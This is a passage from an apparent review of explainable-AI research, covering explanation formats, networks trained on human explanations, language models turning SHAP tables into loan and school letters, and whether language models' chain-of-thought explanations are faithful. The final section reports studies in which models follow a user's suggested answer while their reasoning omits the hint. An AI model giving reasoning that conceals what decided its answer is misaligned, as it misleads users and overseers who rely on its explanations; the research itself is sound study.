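*O*(*x*) ↔ *A*₁(*x*) ∧ … ∧ *A*ₗ(*x*)

In words, the network assigns the label exactly when all the features are present. This is a strong claim, because a network might label a dish spaghetti carbonara by the colour of the sauce and never detect the bacon. Dragoni and Donadello leave to future work the task of checking how well the readable features match what a network has learned.

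Most of the message uses salt, heart disease and the user's age to justify the advice to eat less ham. None of these led the network to identify ham in the photograph. If the network had misidentified smoked salmon as ham, the user would get an equally convincing message about the wrong food.

Dragoni and Donadello tested the messages for 49 days with 120 people. Of these, 92 received the full messages, and the other 28 received only a fixed notice that they had broken a dietary rule. By the end, violations of the rules about single meals had fallen by 77% in the first group and 50% in the second. Violations of the weekly rules had fallen by 40% and 7%.

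These differences are large, but the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The experiment also measured what people ate, not whether they could catch the network's mistakes.

### Trees of sentences

Entailment trees store explanations of answers to questions. *METGEN* (2022) defines one as a tree with the answer, phrased as a statement, at its root and known facts at its leaves. The statements in between are intermediate conclusions. Each must follow from the ones directly below it, in the sense that a person would typically infer it. For example (invented for illustration):

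```
An ice cube left in the sun will turn into liquid.
├── An ice cube left in the sun gets warmer.
│   ├── Sunlight warms the things it falls on.
│   └── An ice cube left in the sun has sunlight falling on it.
└── Ice turns into liquid when it gets warm enough.
```

This format works well for showing that A and B together support a conclusion, because a single step can have several premises. But each node is an ordinary English sentence, and the only relation is that one statement follows from others, so the tree can't distinguish a cause from evidence except through the sentences' wording. The ice might not get warm enough on a freezing day, which makes the conclusion above shaky, but the tree wouldn't show that either.

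*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced a collection of 1,840 trees that expert annotators built for questions with known answers. The average tree has 6.6 nodes and 2.7 steps. When the researchers gave a language model the necessary facts, 35% of the trees it generated had no errors. That result is for a 2021 model on the easiest version of the task. *METGEN* describes two harder versions, one that adds 15 to 20 irrelevant facts and one in which the system must find the facts in a large collection of text.

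These tests compare a generated tree with one that people wrote. A perfect score means the tree gives a good argument for the answer, but it doesn't establish faithfulness.

*Entailer* (2022) addresses part of this problem by having the model check its own tree. The model proposes premises for a statement, then scores whether each premise is true and whether the step from the premises to the statement is valid. Scores run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. This removes premises that the model rates as false, but the tree is faithful only if the system also uses it to choose its answer.

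### Do these formats help explain neural networks?

The blood-sugar method works because the program already has readable premises. Its prediction and its explanation come from the same rules and numbers, much as in MYCIN. A neural network that assesses loans has no such premises, so someone has to find or create them before any of these formats can store them.

*П-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) splits a task in two. A neural network recognises simple concepts, and possibilistic rules then reason about them. For example, the task might be to decide whether two handwritten digits, each either 0 or 1, are the same. For one image, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to "0" and 0.1 to "1", which the system converts to possibilities of 1 and 0.1. The rules then combine the possibilities for both images. The system can justify its answer by reporting that it recognised a 0 in each image.

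This justification is faithful for the second half of the process, because the answer depends on the recognised digits, but it doesn't explain why the network read the handwriting as a 0. The training data also has to label the intermediate concepts. That is easy for digits but would be harder for a lender, who would have to decide what counts as, say, "unstable income" and label thousands of past applications. Baaj and Marquis tested the system on addition problems and sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits. They compared how well it and similar systems solve problems, but didn't test its explanations.

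Baaj also showed in a 2021 talk that two linked sets of possibilistic rules can take the form of a neural network whose units calculate minimums and maximums. This might help programs learn rules from data, but explaining an ordinary neural network requires turning a network into rules, which is the reverse.

The most direct evidence that stored knowledge can improve explanations of neural networks comes from Trepan Reloaded. This method fits a surrogate decision tree to a network's outputs, using an ontology to favour more general concepts when choosing what each branch tests. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, show two such trees for loan decisions, one built with an ontology and one without, which test different features. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), a user study found that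 explanations were easier to understand when their structure resembled the way people think about the data.

The study measured how well people understood the tree, but not how closely the tree matched the network. Favouring general concepts may even make the match worse, because the algorithm no longer chooses a tree only by how well it imitates the network.

Replacing technical terms with a simpler concept can also change the reason an explanation gives. Confalonieri and Guizzardi illustrate such a simplification with a prediction that a patient has an 89% chance of a heart attack. A doctor reads that the reasons were asymptomatic chest pain and an "upsloping peak segment". For the patient, the software replaces both with "high blood pressure", because the example's small ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of the two. The patient might reasonably start taking blood-pressure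 readings, although the doctor's explanation doesn't mention any. Confalonieri and Guizzardi regard testing with people and matching data to the right concepts as open problems.

Asking a language model to write down a structure before it answers doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on that structure. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measured how closely models' answers follow these structures. On one dataset, the score for "strong" faithfulness was 0.68 for Qwen-3 4B but only 0.05 for Llama-3.2 3B. Both are small models, so the scores may not apply to the best current ones, but the gap suggests developers need to test each model separately.

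Errors can also enter when a model turns a correct graph into text. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) had language models write sentences from graphs made of triples and used other models to judge the results. One judge found unfaithful content in 8% of the texts that T5-large, an older model trained for this task, wrote from graphs with one or two triples, and in 26% of those it wrote from graphs with four or more. The share of texts that left out a triple rose from 3% to 27%. Newer models that were only given instructions made far fewer mistakes, but they also made more of them on larger graphs. Graph size matters for explanations because even the explanation of a single cup of coffee contains half a dozen statements.

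Some readers may be better off with the structure itself. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people tried to predict what an AI agent would do. They were more accurate with a decision tree than with an explanation in words, yet they preferred the words. Participants with more computer science experience were more likely to prefer trees. A lender might therefore give its auditors the graph and its applicants the text, as long as both contain the same reasons.

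## How do neural networks learn to write explanations from human examples?

Triples, conceptual graphs and entailment trees all require someone to decide in advance what an explanation can contain. Between about 2016 and 2023, many researchers avoided that step by asking people to explain the correct answers to large numbers of questions, then training neural networks to write similar text. These networks write explanations word by word, so nobody has to design a format.

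### Collecting reasons from people

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, counted 65 datasets of explanations in text. People made some of these by only highlighting the important words, and others by writing freely about subjects such as algebra problems and the behaviour of self-driving cars. Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, describe a project that recorded people's thoughts as they played the arcade game Frogger, so that a network could learn to explain a game-playing program's moves in words.

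The largest collection of freely written explanations was e-SNLI, which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built from an existing dataset of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in a pair either follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or could be true or false (neutral). For example, the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" has the label contradiction and the explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

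The 6,325 people who wrote the explanations saw the correct label first. They highlighted the words that mattered for it, then wrote a sentence that reused at least half of the highlighted words. The researchers checked 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of just under 10%. The rate was nearly 20% for entailment, partly because the second sentence often repeats part of the first, which leaves little to explain.

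Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected explanations about pictures:

- **VQA-X** has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about 28,180 images, such as "Is this a healthy meal?" The researchers avoided questions like the colour of a banana, which are hard to say anything useful about. They also included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers, so a network can't do well by memorising one reason per question.
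- **ACT-X** has 54,090 explanations, three for each of 18,030 images of people doing 397 activities. Writers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words, without naming the activity.

For some of the images, people also outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

### Before, after or at the same time

A system can produce its answer and its explanation in three orders. Sun writes them as probabilities, where *x* is the input, *y* the answer and *z* the explanation:

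| Order | What the system computes | Can the text influence the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, then predict | *p*(*z* given *x*), then *p*(*y* given *x* and *z*) | Yes |
| Predict, then explain | *p*(*y* given *x*), then *p*(*z* given *x* and *y*) | No, because the answer is already fixed |
| Both at once | *p*(*y* and *z* given *x*) | Only if the network writes the explanation before the answer |

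An explanation written after the answer could still accurately describe how the system decided. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls this "explanatory" faithfulness, and reserves "causal" faithfulness for cases where the answer also depends on the explanation, which is possible only if the explanation comes first.

The table describes a system after training. During training, explanations can affect the answers whether the system answers or explains first, provided the part that answers and the part that explains share some weights.

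### A network that writes and points

In Park and colleagues' model, one network uses the image and the question to predict an answer. A second network then takes all three and divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid. It gives each square a weight, combines the squares according to their weights, and writes the explanation from the result. The weights can be displayed over the image to show where the model is "pointing". The second network learns the weights from the written explanations alone, since the researchers used the outlines people drew only for testing.

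Judges compared the model's text with a human explanation, without knowing which was which, for 1,000 correct answers from each dataset. They rated the model's text at least as good in 45.1% of the VQA-X cases and 38.2% of the ACT-X cases. For a version trained on ordinary image descriptions, the rates were 34.5% and 22.9%, which suggests that collecting explanations was worthwhile.

In another test, people judged whether the model had answered correctly. They saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. Half of the model's answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

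| What people saw | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and pointing, trained on descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Text and pointing, trained on explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

These are large gains, but the model writes its explanation to fit its answer, so the explanation can reveal the answer. If the correct activity is mowing the lawn and the explanation mentions a carpet, the model has probably answered "vacuuming", and a reader can tell that the answer is wrong without knowing why the model chose it. People using such a system in practice also wouldn't have the correct answer.

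### Does explaining first make the text matter?

Camburu and colleagues used e-SNLI to train some networks to give the label before the explanation and others to give the explanation first. In the explanation-first system, the part that chooses the label receives only the explanation, not the original sentences.

| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
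| Label first, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first, then label | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The last column comes from a hand check of 100 test pairs and counts only those the network labeled correctly. The two systems differ in more than order. The explain-first network also had an attention mechanism for drawing on particular words, and without it that network scored 49.8%. The researchers had also tuned the label-first network for accurate labels rather than good explanations.

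Researchers had to check the explanations by hand because BLEU, the usual automatic score, measures overlap in wording. One person's explanations scored 22.5 against two other people's. The label-first network scored 22.4, although only about a third of its explanations were correct. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that papers using e-SNLI usually compare just 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

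Camburu and colleagues thought that generating the explanation before the label gave more reason to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) disagreed in *NILE*, arguing that the first network must already have inferred the correct label to write an explanation of it. The second network can then predict the label from the explanation's sentence pattern alone, because people tended to write "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "X implies Y" for entailment.

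Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, writes three explanations for every pair of sentences, one in favour of each label. A second network reads the explanations along with the sentences and chooses a label. To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, Kumar and Talukdar replaced them with random ones written for the same labels but about other sentences. In one version of the system, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. After they trained the second network to score matching explanations above mismatched ones, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to random guessing among three labels.

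An explanation can come before the prediction and still have almost no effect on it, and the only way to find out is to change the explanation. Making the explanation affect the prediction also reduced accuracy. On a dataset with other kinds of text, the retrained system was right about 73% of the time, compared with 79% for a version that predicted first. The swap test also doesn't show why the first network wrote those explanations.

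Explain-first systems that predict the label from the explanation alone have a further problem, because the explanations people write often make sense only alongside the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested this in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, using multiple-choice questions about everyday life. A network given only the answer options and a human explanation chose correctly 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% when it also had the question.

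Wiegreffe and colleagues preferred a single network that produces both the answer and the explanation. They tested whether noise in the input damaged the two to a similar degree, and whether the same input words influenced both. The results were encouraging, but the researchers describe such a link between answer and explanation as necessary for faithfulness, so finding one does not show that the explanations are faithful.

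### "Snowboarding is not done outside"

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, set out to make the explain-first e-SNLI system contradict itself. Their method had four steps:

1. Train another network to work backwards, from the first sentence of a pair and an explanation to a second sentence that might have produced that explanation.
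2. Turn each of the system's explanations into a contradictory one, by deleting "not" or by changing the pattern. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
3. Use the backwards network to find a second sentence that might produce the contradictory explanation.
4. Give the new pair to the original system and see whether it writes exactly that explanation.

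In one case, the first sentence was "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair." When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the system labeled the pair an entailment and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." When the researchers changed the second sentence to "The guy is outside", the system labeled the pair a contradiction and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

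Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the method found 540 distinct contradictions. The researchers estimated that about 443 of them, or 4.5% of the test set, involved realistic sentences. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had failed, so an ordinary user might rarely notice one. But the method counted only exact matches, so it would have missed contradictions worded differently.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong with the decision or the explanation, but not which. The system may have processed snowboarding differently in the two cases. If so, both explanations may accurately reflect what it did, and the fault lies in the decision. That is quite possible here, because the label depended entirely on the explanation.

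### Whose reasons does the network learn?

The main weakness of this approach is in the training target. For their label-first network, Camburu and colleagues minimised this quantity:

*L* = α *L*(label) + (1 − α) *L*(explanation)

The first term grows when the network gives the wrong label, and the second grows when its text departs from what the person wrote. The constant α, set to 0.6, balances the two. Neither term measures whether the explanation matches how the network reached its label. The network is trained to reproduce a person's reason for the correct answer, and the data contains no record of its own reasons.

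This matters because networks often learn shortcuts. In the dataset behind e-SNLI, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions, and a network given only the second sentence of each pair can still label 67% of them correctly. Suppose a network chooses "contradiction" because it detected "sleeping", then writes "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously." Both terms of the formula would be low, so training would count the result as a success.

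Camburu and colleagues found that the shortcut works much worse for explanations. A network given only the second sentence got 66% of labels right but only about 7% of explanations. A network that explains well has therefore probably used both sentences, but it may have used them only to write the explanation and still chosen the label by the shortcut.

Park, Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged the problem in *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work on pictures, where they wrote that the text "may not directly reflect the model's decision process". That version displayed two maps, one for choosing the answer and one for writing the explanation. For a picture of a skier, the answer map covered the skis and legs, while the explanation map covered different evidence.

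The 2018 results show a more striking gap on ACT-X, where the explanation map's correlation with the regions people had outlined was 0.39 and the answer map's was only 0.01. Park and colleagues present this as evidence that learning to explain improves pointing. But it could equally mean that the model bases its answer on something else and then points to what a person would point to.

*TED*, a method from IBM, is explicitly designed to imitate human explanations. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) compare it to training a new loan officer, who learns from a supervisor both to reject an application and to give "insufficient salary" as the reason. Each combination of decision and reason becomes one category, and an ordinary classifier learns to choose among them.

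On about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, the classifier chose the right reason 99.4% of the time. Hind and colleagues say this may be artificially high, because they generated the reasons from two simple rules and changed any labels that conflicted with those rules. The method lets an auditor list every reason the system could give, but an applicant who reads "insufficient salary" learns only what a supervisor would probably have said.

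Imitation also depends on people giving similar explanations. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) argue that if human explanations for a task differ greatly, it is unreasonable to expect a model trained on them to do any better.

### The case for imitating people

Park and colleagues defended their text in 2016 on the grounds that users who know nothing about neural networks may find it clearer than a display of the network's internal workings. Hind and colleagues argue for taught explanations much as Wick and Thompson argued against traces: a view of the inner workings suits a system's builders better than its users. A reason in familiar terms is also easy to compare with the case. If the text justifies "healthy meal" by mentioning vegetables and there are none on the plate, the user has grounds to doubt the answer, however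 the model arrived at it. (Studies of other kinds of explanation give a more mixed picture of how much they help users.)

Training on human explanations can also improve a network's answers. According to Gurrapu and colleagues, this was the original purpose of collecting them. In 2007, researchers used people's reasons mainly to help a program classify texts rather than to explain its output. The benefit varies. On e-SNLI, explanations left label accuracy unchanged but made the network's internal representations of sentences more useful for other tasks, with significant improvements on four measures and a decline on one. In Hind and colleagues' test on tic-tac-toe, adding reasons raised the share of correct moves from 96.5% to 97.4%. Such gains come from giving the network more information during training, so they don't require the explanations to be faithful.

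In 2022, prompting began to replace training on human-written explanations. Researchers found that a large language model would write out its reasoning if asked, so they no longer needed thousands of human examples for each new task. Whether a model explains before or after it answers still matters in principle, though *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that explaining first did not make newer models' explanations more faithful.

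Some researchers still train models to write explanations, but also give them information about the model being explained. Sun describes one such method, G-TEx. It identifies the input words that appear to have mattered most for the prediction and feeds them, as a graph, into the network that writes the explanation. This made the explanations more faithful on a test that inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions those that change the answer.

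## Does a language model make an explicit explanation format unnecessary?

Developers can also put another model's output into a prompt and ask a language model to explain the decision. The language model then orders the facts, connects them and chooses the words. If this works reliably, nobody needs the concept-based formats that Baaj and colleagues called for in 2019.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced one such system, XAIstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an account of how SHAP works, the prediction, and a table of every feature's value and SHAP value. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the predictive model could have made that prediction.

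In one of their examples, the model refused an unemployed 27-year-old a loan of 750 marks. The table lists the applicant's housing as rented, but GPT-4 wrote that they live "in their own house". It also called savings of under 100 marks "significant".

### From a table to a letter and back

Van Den Bulck and colleagues used a more careful version of this method in their 2026 study of four kinds of decision, including the refused German loans. For a refused loan, the prompt has five parts:

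1. A description of the data and of what the model predicts, including a statement that the model did not use protected attributes such as sex and age.
2. An explanation of what SHAP values mean.
3. The applicant's profile, with averages or distributions for approved applicants, the estimated risk and the threshold for refusal.
4. The three features with the largest SHAP values, in order.
5. Instructions for the letter. It must explain the estimate, give the order and direction of the three features, and tell the applicant what to do next, in at most 250 words and without SHAP numbers.

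One language model writes the letter. A second one, from a different company, reads the letter without seeing the source figures and records the rank, direction and value it gives for each feature. The researchers then compare this record with the source. For the applicant who wanted a 48-month loan, the comparison looks like this:

| Feature | In the prompt | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | First, towards refusal, 48 months | "The most influential factor working against your application", 48 months |
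| Checking account | Second, towards refusal, 0–200 marks | "The second most important factor", 0–200 marks |
| Credit history | Third, towards approval | "Actually worked in your favor" |

The letter got full marks. The check seems fairly reliable because when the researchers went through 100 of these records by hand, 94 were entirely correct.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) introduced the method in *How good is my story?*. To test it on narratives with deliberate errors, they shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narratives, and the check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 human-written narratives, and seven of those eight contained a mistake or an ambiguity.

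### Errors of value, direction and rank

Van Den Bulck and colleagues ran five language models on 400 decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law-school admissions. The table shows how often each model got a feature's value, direction and rank right:

| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
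| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Many narratives can contain an error even when average accuracy is high, because each narrative makes several claims. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started from 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3 that covered four features each. Average accuracy was 99% for value, 96% for direction and 90% for rank, but 31 of the narratives had at least one error. He and Martens had deliberately picked the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. The human writers in the 2024 study also made mistakes, getting about 97% of directions right, much the same as the language models it tested.

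Van Den Bulck and colleagues found that in 86% of the errors of direction, the language model presented something that had counted in a person's favour as a reason against them. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better.

The letters gave the right direction for the most important feature to 70% of men but only 37% of women, because more women than men had one to five years' experience. A lender or employer could therefore give some groups worse explanations even if the language model did not use group membership.

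Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues provoked the same behaviour on purpose. They reversed the direction of every feature in the prompt, so that a table might show that scoring goals reduced a football team's chance of having the "man of the match". The language models should have reported the reversed directions, but they restored the original direction for 15 to 31% of the features. The restored claims make more sense for football, but an explanation has to describe the model being explained. If that model has learned something absurd, its users need to know, and this behaviour would hide it from them.

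Sometimes nothing in the list of top features supports the decision. The threshold for assigning students to remedial classes was only a 10% risk of failing, and for a third of the students in the sample, all three top features pointed towards passing. An honest letter would have had to explain how low the threshold was. The two Mistral models instead presented favourable features as risks, for example by writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

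Strict prompts don't prevent such errors. The system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* gave Phi-2, a small language model, a short list of the main factors in a credit decision and told it to avoid jargon and numerals. In one audited case, Phi-2 reversed the direction of three of the four factors. One case can't establish an error rate, and Phi-2 is far weaker than current models, but the paper's advice to check the text after generation applies to stronger models too.

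### Causes that the table does not contain

The letter about the 48-month loan got full marks, yet it includes claims that nobody could check against the prompt. It says that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which "raised concerns" about the applicant's ability to repay. The model is a random forest, which has no such concerns, and the SHAP value shows only that the balance raised its estimate.

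The letter ends by advising the applicant to ask for a loan "ideally closer to 18 months". The prompt required advice but contained no counterfactual, so the language model had to guess what would help.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions "assumptions" and ask for them in their own prompt. They instruct the language model to suggest briefly why each feature could have had its effect, for instance that fouls hurt a team's chances because people dislike aggressive play. These suggestions make a list of numbers read like an explanation, but they worried some of the data scientists surveyed by Martens and colleagues. One described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

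It is hard to measure how often the added causes are wrong, because the table has no entry to compare them with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is under a language model. For example, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five.

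The perplexity measure failed on narratives written from the reversed tables. For two of the four language models, perplexity fell, probably because the models generated plausible-sounding reasons for absurd claims. Even a perfect version would detect only implausible causes and would miss plausible ones that played no part in the decision.

In the student data, the prompt stated that the model had not used health, so any claim that health affected the outcome was easy to identify as false. GPT-4o-mini still mentioned health in 28% of its letters to students in poor health, and almost half of its mentions of health made this claim.

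### Checking and rewriting

A program that finds errors in an explanation can also send it back for correction. In a loop built by He and Martens, one language model writes a narrative, another extracts its claims, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. The first model then receives a list of the features it got wrong and the type of each error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, two rewrites cut the number of unfaithful narratives from 30 to 3.

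Another version added a critic whose only job was to make the text flow better, and 28 narratives were still unfaithful after two rewrites. The critic sometimes suggested grouping similar features together, which changed their order, or reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense. A developer who wants both accuracy and style would do better to check accuracy last.

The loop's own checker produced these counts, and the researchers reviewed by hand only the narratives it flagged, so some errors may have survived. The checker also made mistakes, such as misreading the order of features when the text called one effect "slight" and another "minor". The loop does not catch causes added to the narrative, since it checks only rank, direction and value.

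### The case for doing without a format

The best evidence that a language model can organise facts by itself comes from Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*. Their system gives GPT-4o a one-sentence instruction, a note on what the model predicts, and a list of entries like this one for a house:

> (Living area square feet, 2090.00, 16382.07)

From this, GPT-4o can write that the 2,090-square-foot living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. With no examples, it got the maximum score for both accuracy and completeness. Adding one hand-written example raised the score for matching the style users wanted from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4, but accuracy fell from 4 to 3.3.

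The grader, another copy of GPT-4o, may have caused part of that fall. Its grades matched human judgements on 96% of the accuracy test cases, but it sometimes marked correct narratives as wrong. It may have rejected phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no averages to compare them with.

The other main argument is that language models are flexible. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) says they need no expert to set them up and aren't limited by predetermined rules, but warns that they make things up. Developers can lose this flexibility by giving the model too much guidance. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) found that Explingo's output followed its examples so strictly that it left little room for a narrative.

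These systems still use a format. Explingo's entries have three fixed fields, and the prompt for the German loans adds rank and averages. The developers have removed the text plan, so the language model has to infer how the facts relate. The letter introduces credit history with "On a more positive note", a contrast justified by the opposite signs of the SHAP values, but nothing in the prompt supports its explanation of why a low balance matters.

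The checker also needs a small explanation format, a record of ranks, directions and values that the second language model reconstructs from the finished text. If the format had a field for causes, and an earlier step could fill it from the model being explained, a program could check the causes too.

### The case for explicit knowledge

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Explaining* that a system can explain what it is doing only if it understands what it is doing, which requires explicit knowledge of causes as well as correlations. In their view, explanations added to a black box afterwards are rationales that may have nothing to do with how it reached its output, so a better format for SHAP values would not satisfy them.

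Their alternative is an agent that reasons in a formal language made of concepts from an ontology. In a demonstration, a person asks two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, to find some lost keys. The vehicle converts the request into concepts and finds a plan for lost objects. The plan requires a description of the keys and the place where their owner last saw them, so the vehicle asks for both. On-screen panels show each step of this reasoning in English.

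As with MYCIN, the explanation comes from the reasoning that produced the behaviour. The agent can also adapt its wording to its listener. It tells the drone that the keys are north of the couch, but would tell a person that they are behind the couch.

Nirenburg and colleagues use language models only for work that needs no explanation or where mistakes would not make the agent unreliable. They leave machine-learned parts, such as those that control the robots' movement, unexplained. This division is reasonable for a robot with a known set of tasks, but it offers little to a lender that already relies on a random forest, unless the lender is willing to replace that model. The paper presents a demonstration rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish that people get better explanations this way.

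A compromise is to let explicit methods determine the explanation's content and use a language model only to word it. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework of this kind. Its first level is meant to match the explanation to the model, its second adds human expertise, and language models help with the third, which makes the result understandable to the public.

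### Fuzzy rules and a language model

In *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems*, Perez-Ferreiro, Catala and colleagues (2025) built such a compromise and tested it on heart disease. A fuzzy rule-based system does the reasoning, including with vague or uncertain information, and a language model puts the result into words.

Fuzzy rules suit this job because they connect numbers to everyday words. A rule might define a cholesterol level as "high" to degree 0.8. A language model that receives only the number has to classify the level without that definition.

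The researchers found a statistically significant difference in invented content between the set-ups they compared (p < 0.001), which they take as a hint of good faithfulness. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how much invention the rules prevented. The texts were also significantly shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Length matters because language models tend to over-explain, and each extra sentence could invent another cause.

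Rules also help when a system has to combine several explanations. *Virtual Assistant supported by Fusion of Fuzzy Rule-based Explainers* describes a prototype that diagnoses diabetes and heart disease using two sets of fuzzy rules. A survey with 48 valid responses compared four ways of merging the two explanations. The one that did best presented the conditions shared by both explanations as the main factors and the rest as supporting evidence. This simple text plan depends on having separate conditions to compare.

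### Does structured input reduce invention?

The most direct comparison comes from research on explaining the behaviour of agents such as robots. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) observed what an agent did in different situations, learned a compact description of its behaviour, and gave that description to a language model.

A later paper, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), compared giving a language model a decision path (the conditions that led to an action), raw records of the agent's states, or no information about the agent's behaviour. The decision path led to far fewer hallucinations of every type. The raw records sometimes led to more hallucinations than no information, apparently because the model made fewer assumptions when it had no information. However, its explanations were also less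 accurate in that case.

The paper found no significant correlation between hallucinations and how well a language model could predict the agent's actions. An explanation can therefore support good predictions and still contain invented details.

Martens and colleagues also compared stories written with and without an extracted explanation. In one example, an image classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed the label. GPT-4 wrote one story with this information about the cloud and another with only the picture's content and the label. The extra information helped a little. Across all the images, readers found the stories written with it at least as convincing as their own explanations 75.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% for stories written without any evidence of how the classifier worked.

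Clear instructions can partly replace an explicit format. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues replaced their detailed prompt with a minimal one containing the same data, rank accuracy fell from 82–93% to 64–80%, depending on the language model.

None of these experiments gives a language model the same facts in two different formats. A decision path contains different information from a list of states, and fuzzy rules contain more than a row of numbers. The results support extracting better facts before the model writes an explanation, but they don't show whether a graph of concepts would work better than a plain table with the same content.

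A language model can also write a rule-based program that produces the text, instead of writing the text directly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) tested this on 75 sets of structured facts, using annotators who didn't know which system had written each text. The rules produced fewer minor hallucinations than a language model that wrote each text directly, and the fewest awkward sentences. They still produced some hallucinations, possibly because the model had learned from texts that contained them. But a typical rule is only five lines of code, so a developer can find the faulty one and correct it for every later reader.

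## Do language models' explanations of their own answers match how they reached them?

A language model's explanation of its own answer usually helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, but it can leave out the factor that decided the answer. Researchers have no table of SHAP values to compare the explanation with, so they change the question or the explanation and observe what else changes.

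### Reasons before and after the answer

Language models sometimes explain an answer after giving it. If a user asks why a model refused a loan, for example, the model generates a reason from text that now contains both the application and the refusal. It may use different parts of the application than it used to make the decision, so the explanation can leave out whatever led to the refusal.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before the answer meant for the user. Developers train language models called reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

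A model's reasoning text can influence its answer, but the model still has access to the whole prompt when it writes that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes two routes to an answer, one through the reasoning text and a shortcut directly from the prompt. If a hint in the prompt affects the answer through the shortcut, the answer can change while the reasoning stays nearly the same.

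A hint can also shape a model's reasoning without appearing in it. If a user writes "I think the answer is A", the model may argue for A when it otherwise would not have, and never mention the user's opinion.

### Three tests

The hint test checks for both problems. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates it with the question "3! equals what?" and the options (A) 3 and (B) 6. Without a hint, the model works out that 1 × 2 × 3 is 6 and picks B. When someone adds that the suggested answer is A, it writes "3! = 3" and picks A. Only the suggestion changed, and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

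In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that either suggested an answer or contained worked examples in which the right option was always A. These biases changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a pattern such as "always A" might affect a model that has not recognised it, in which case nobody should expect the model to report it.

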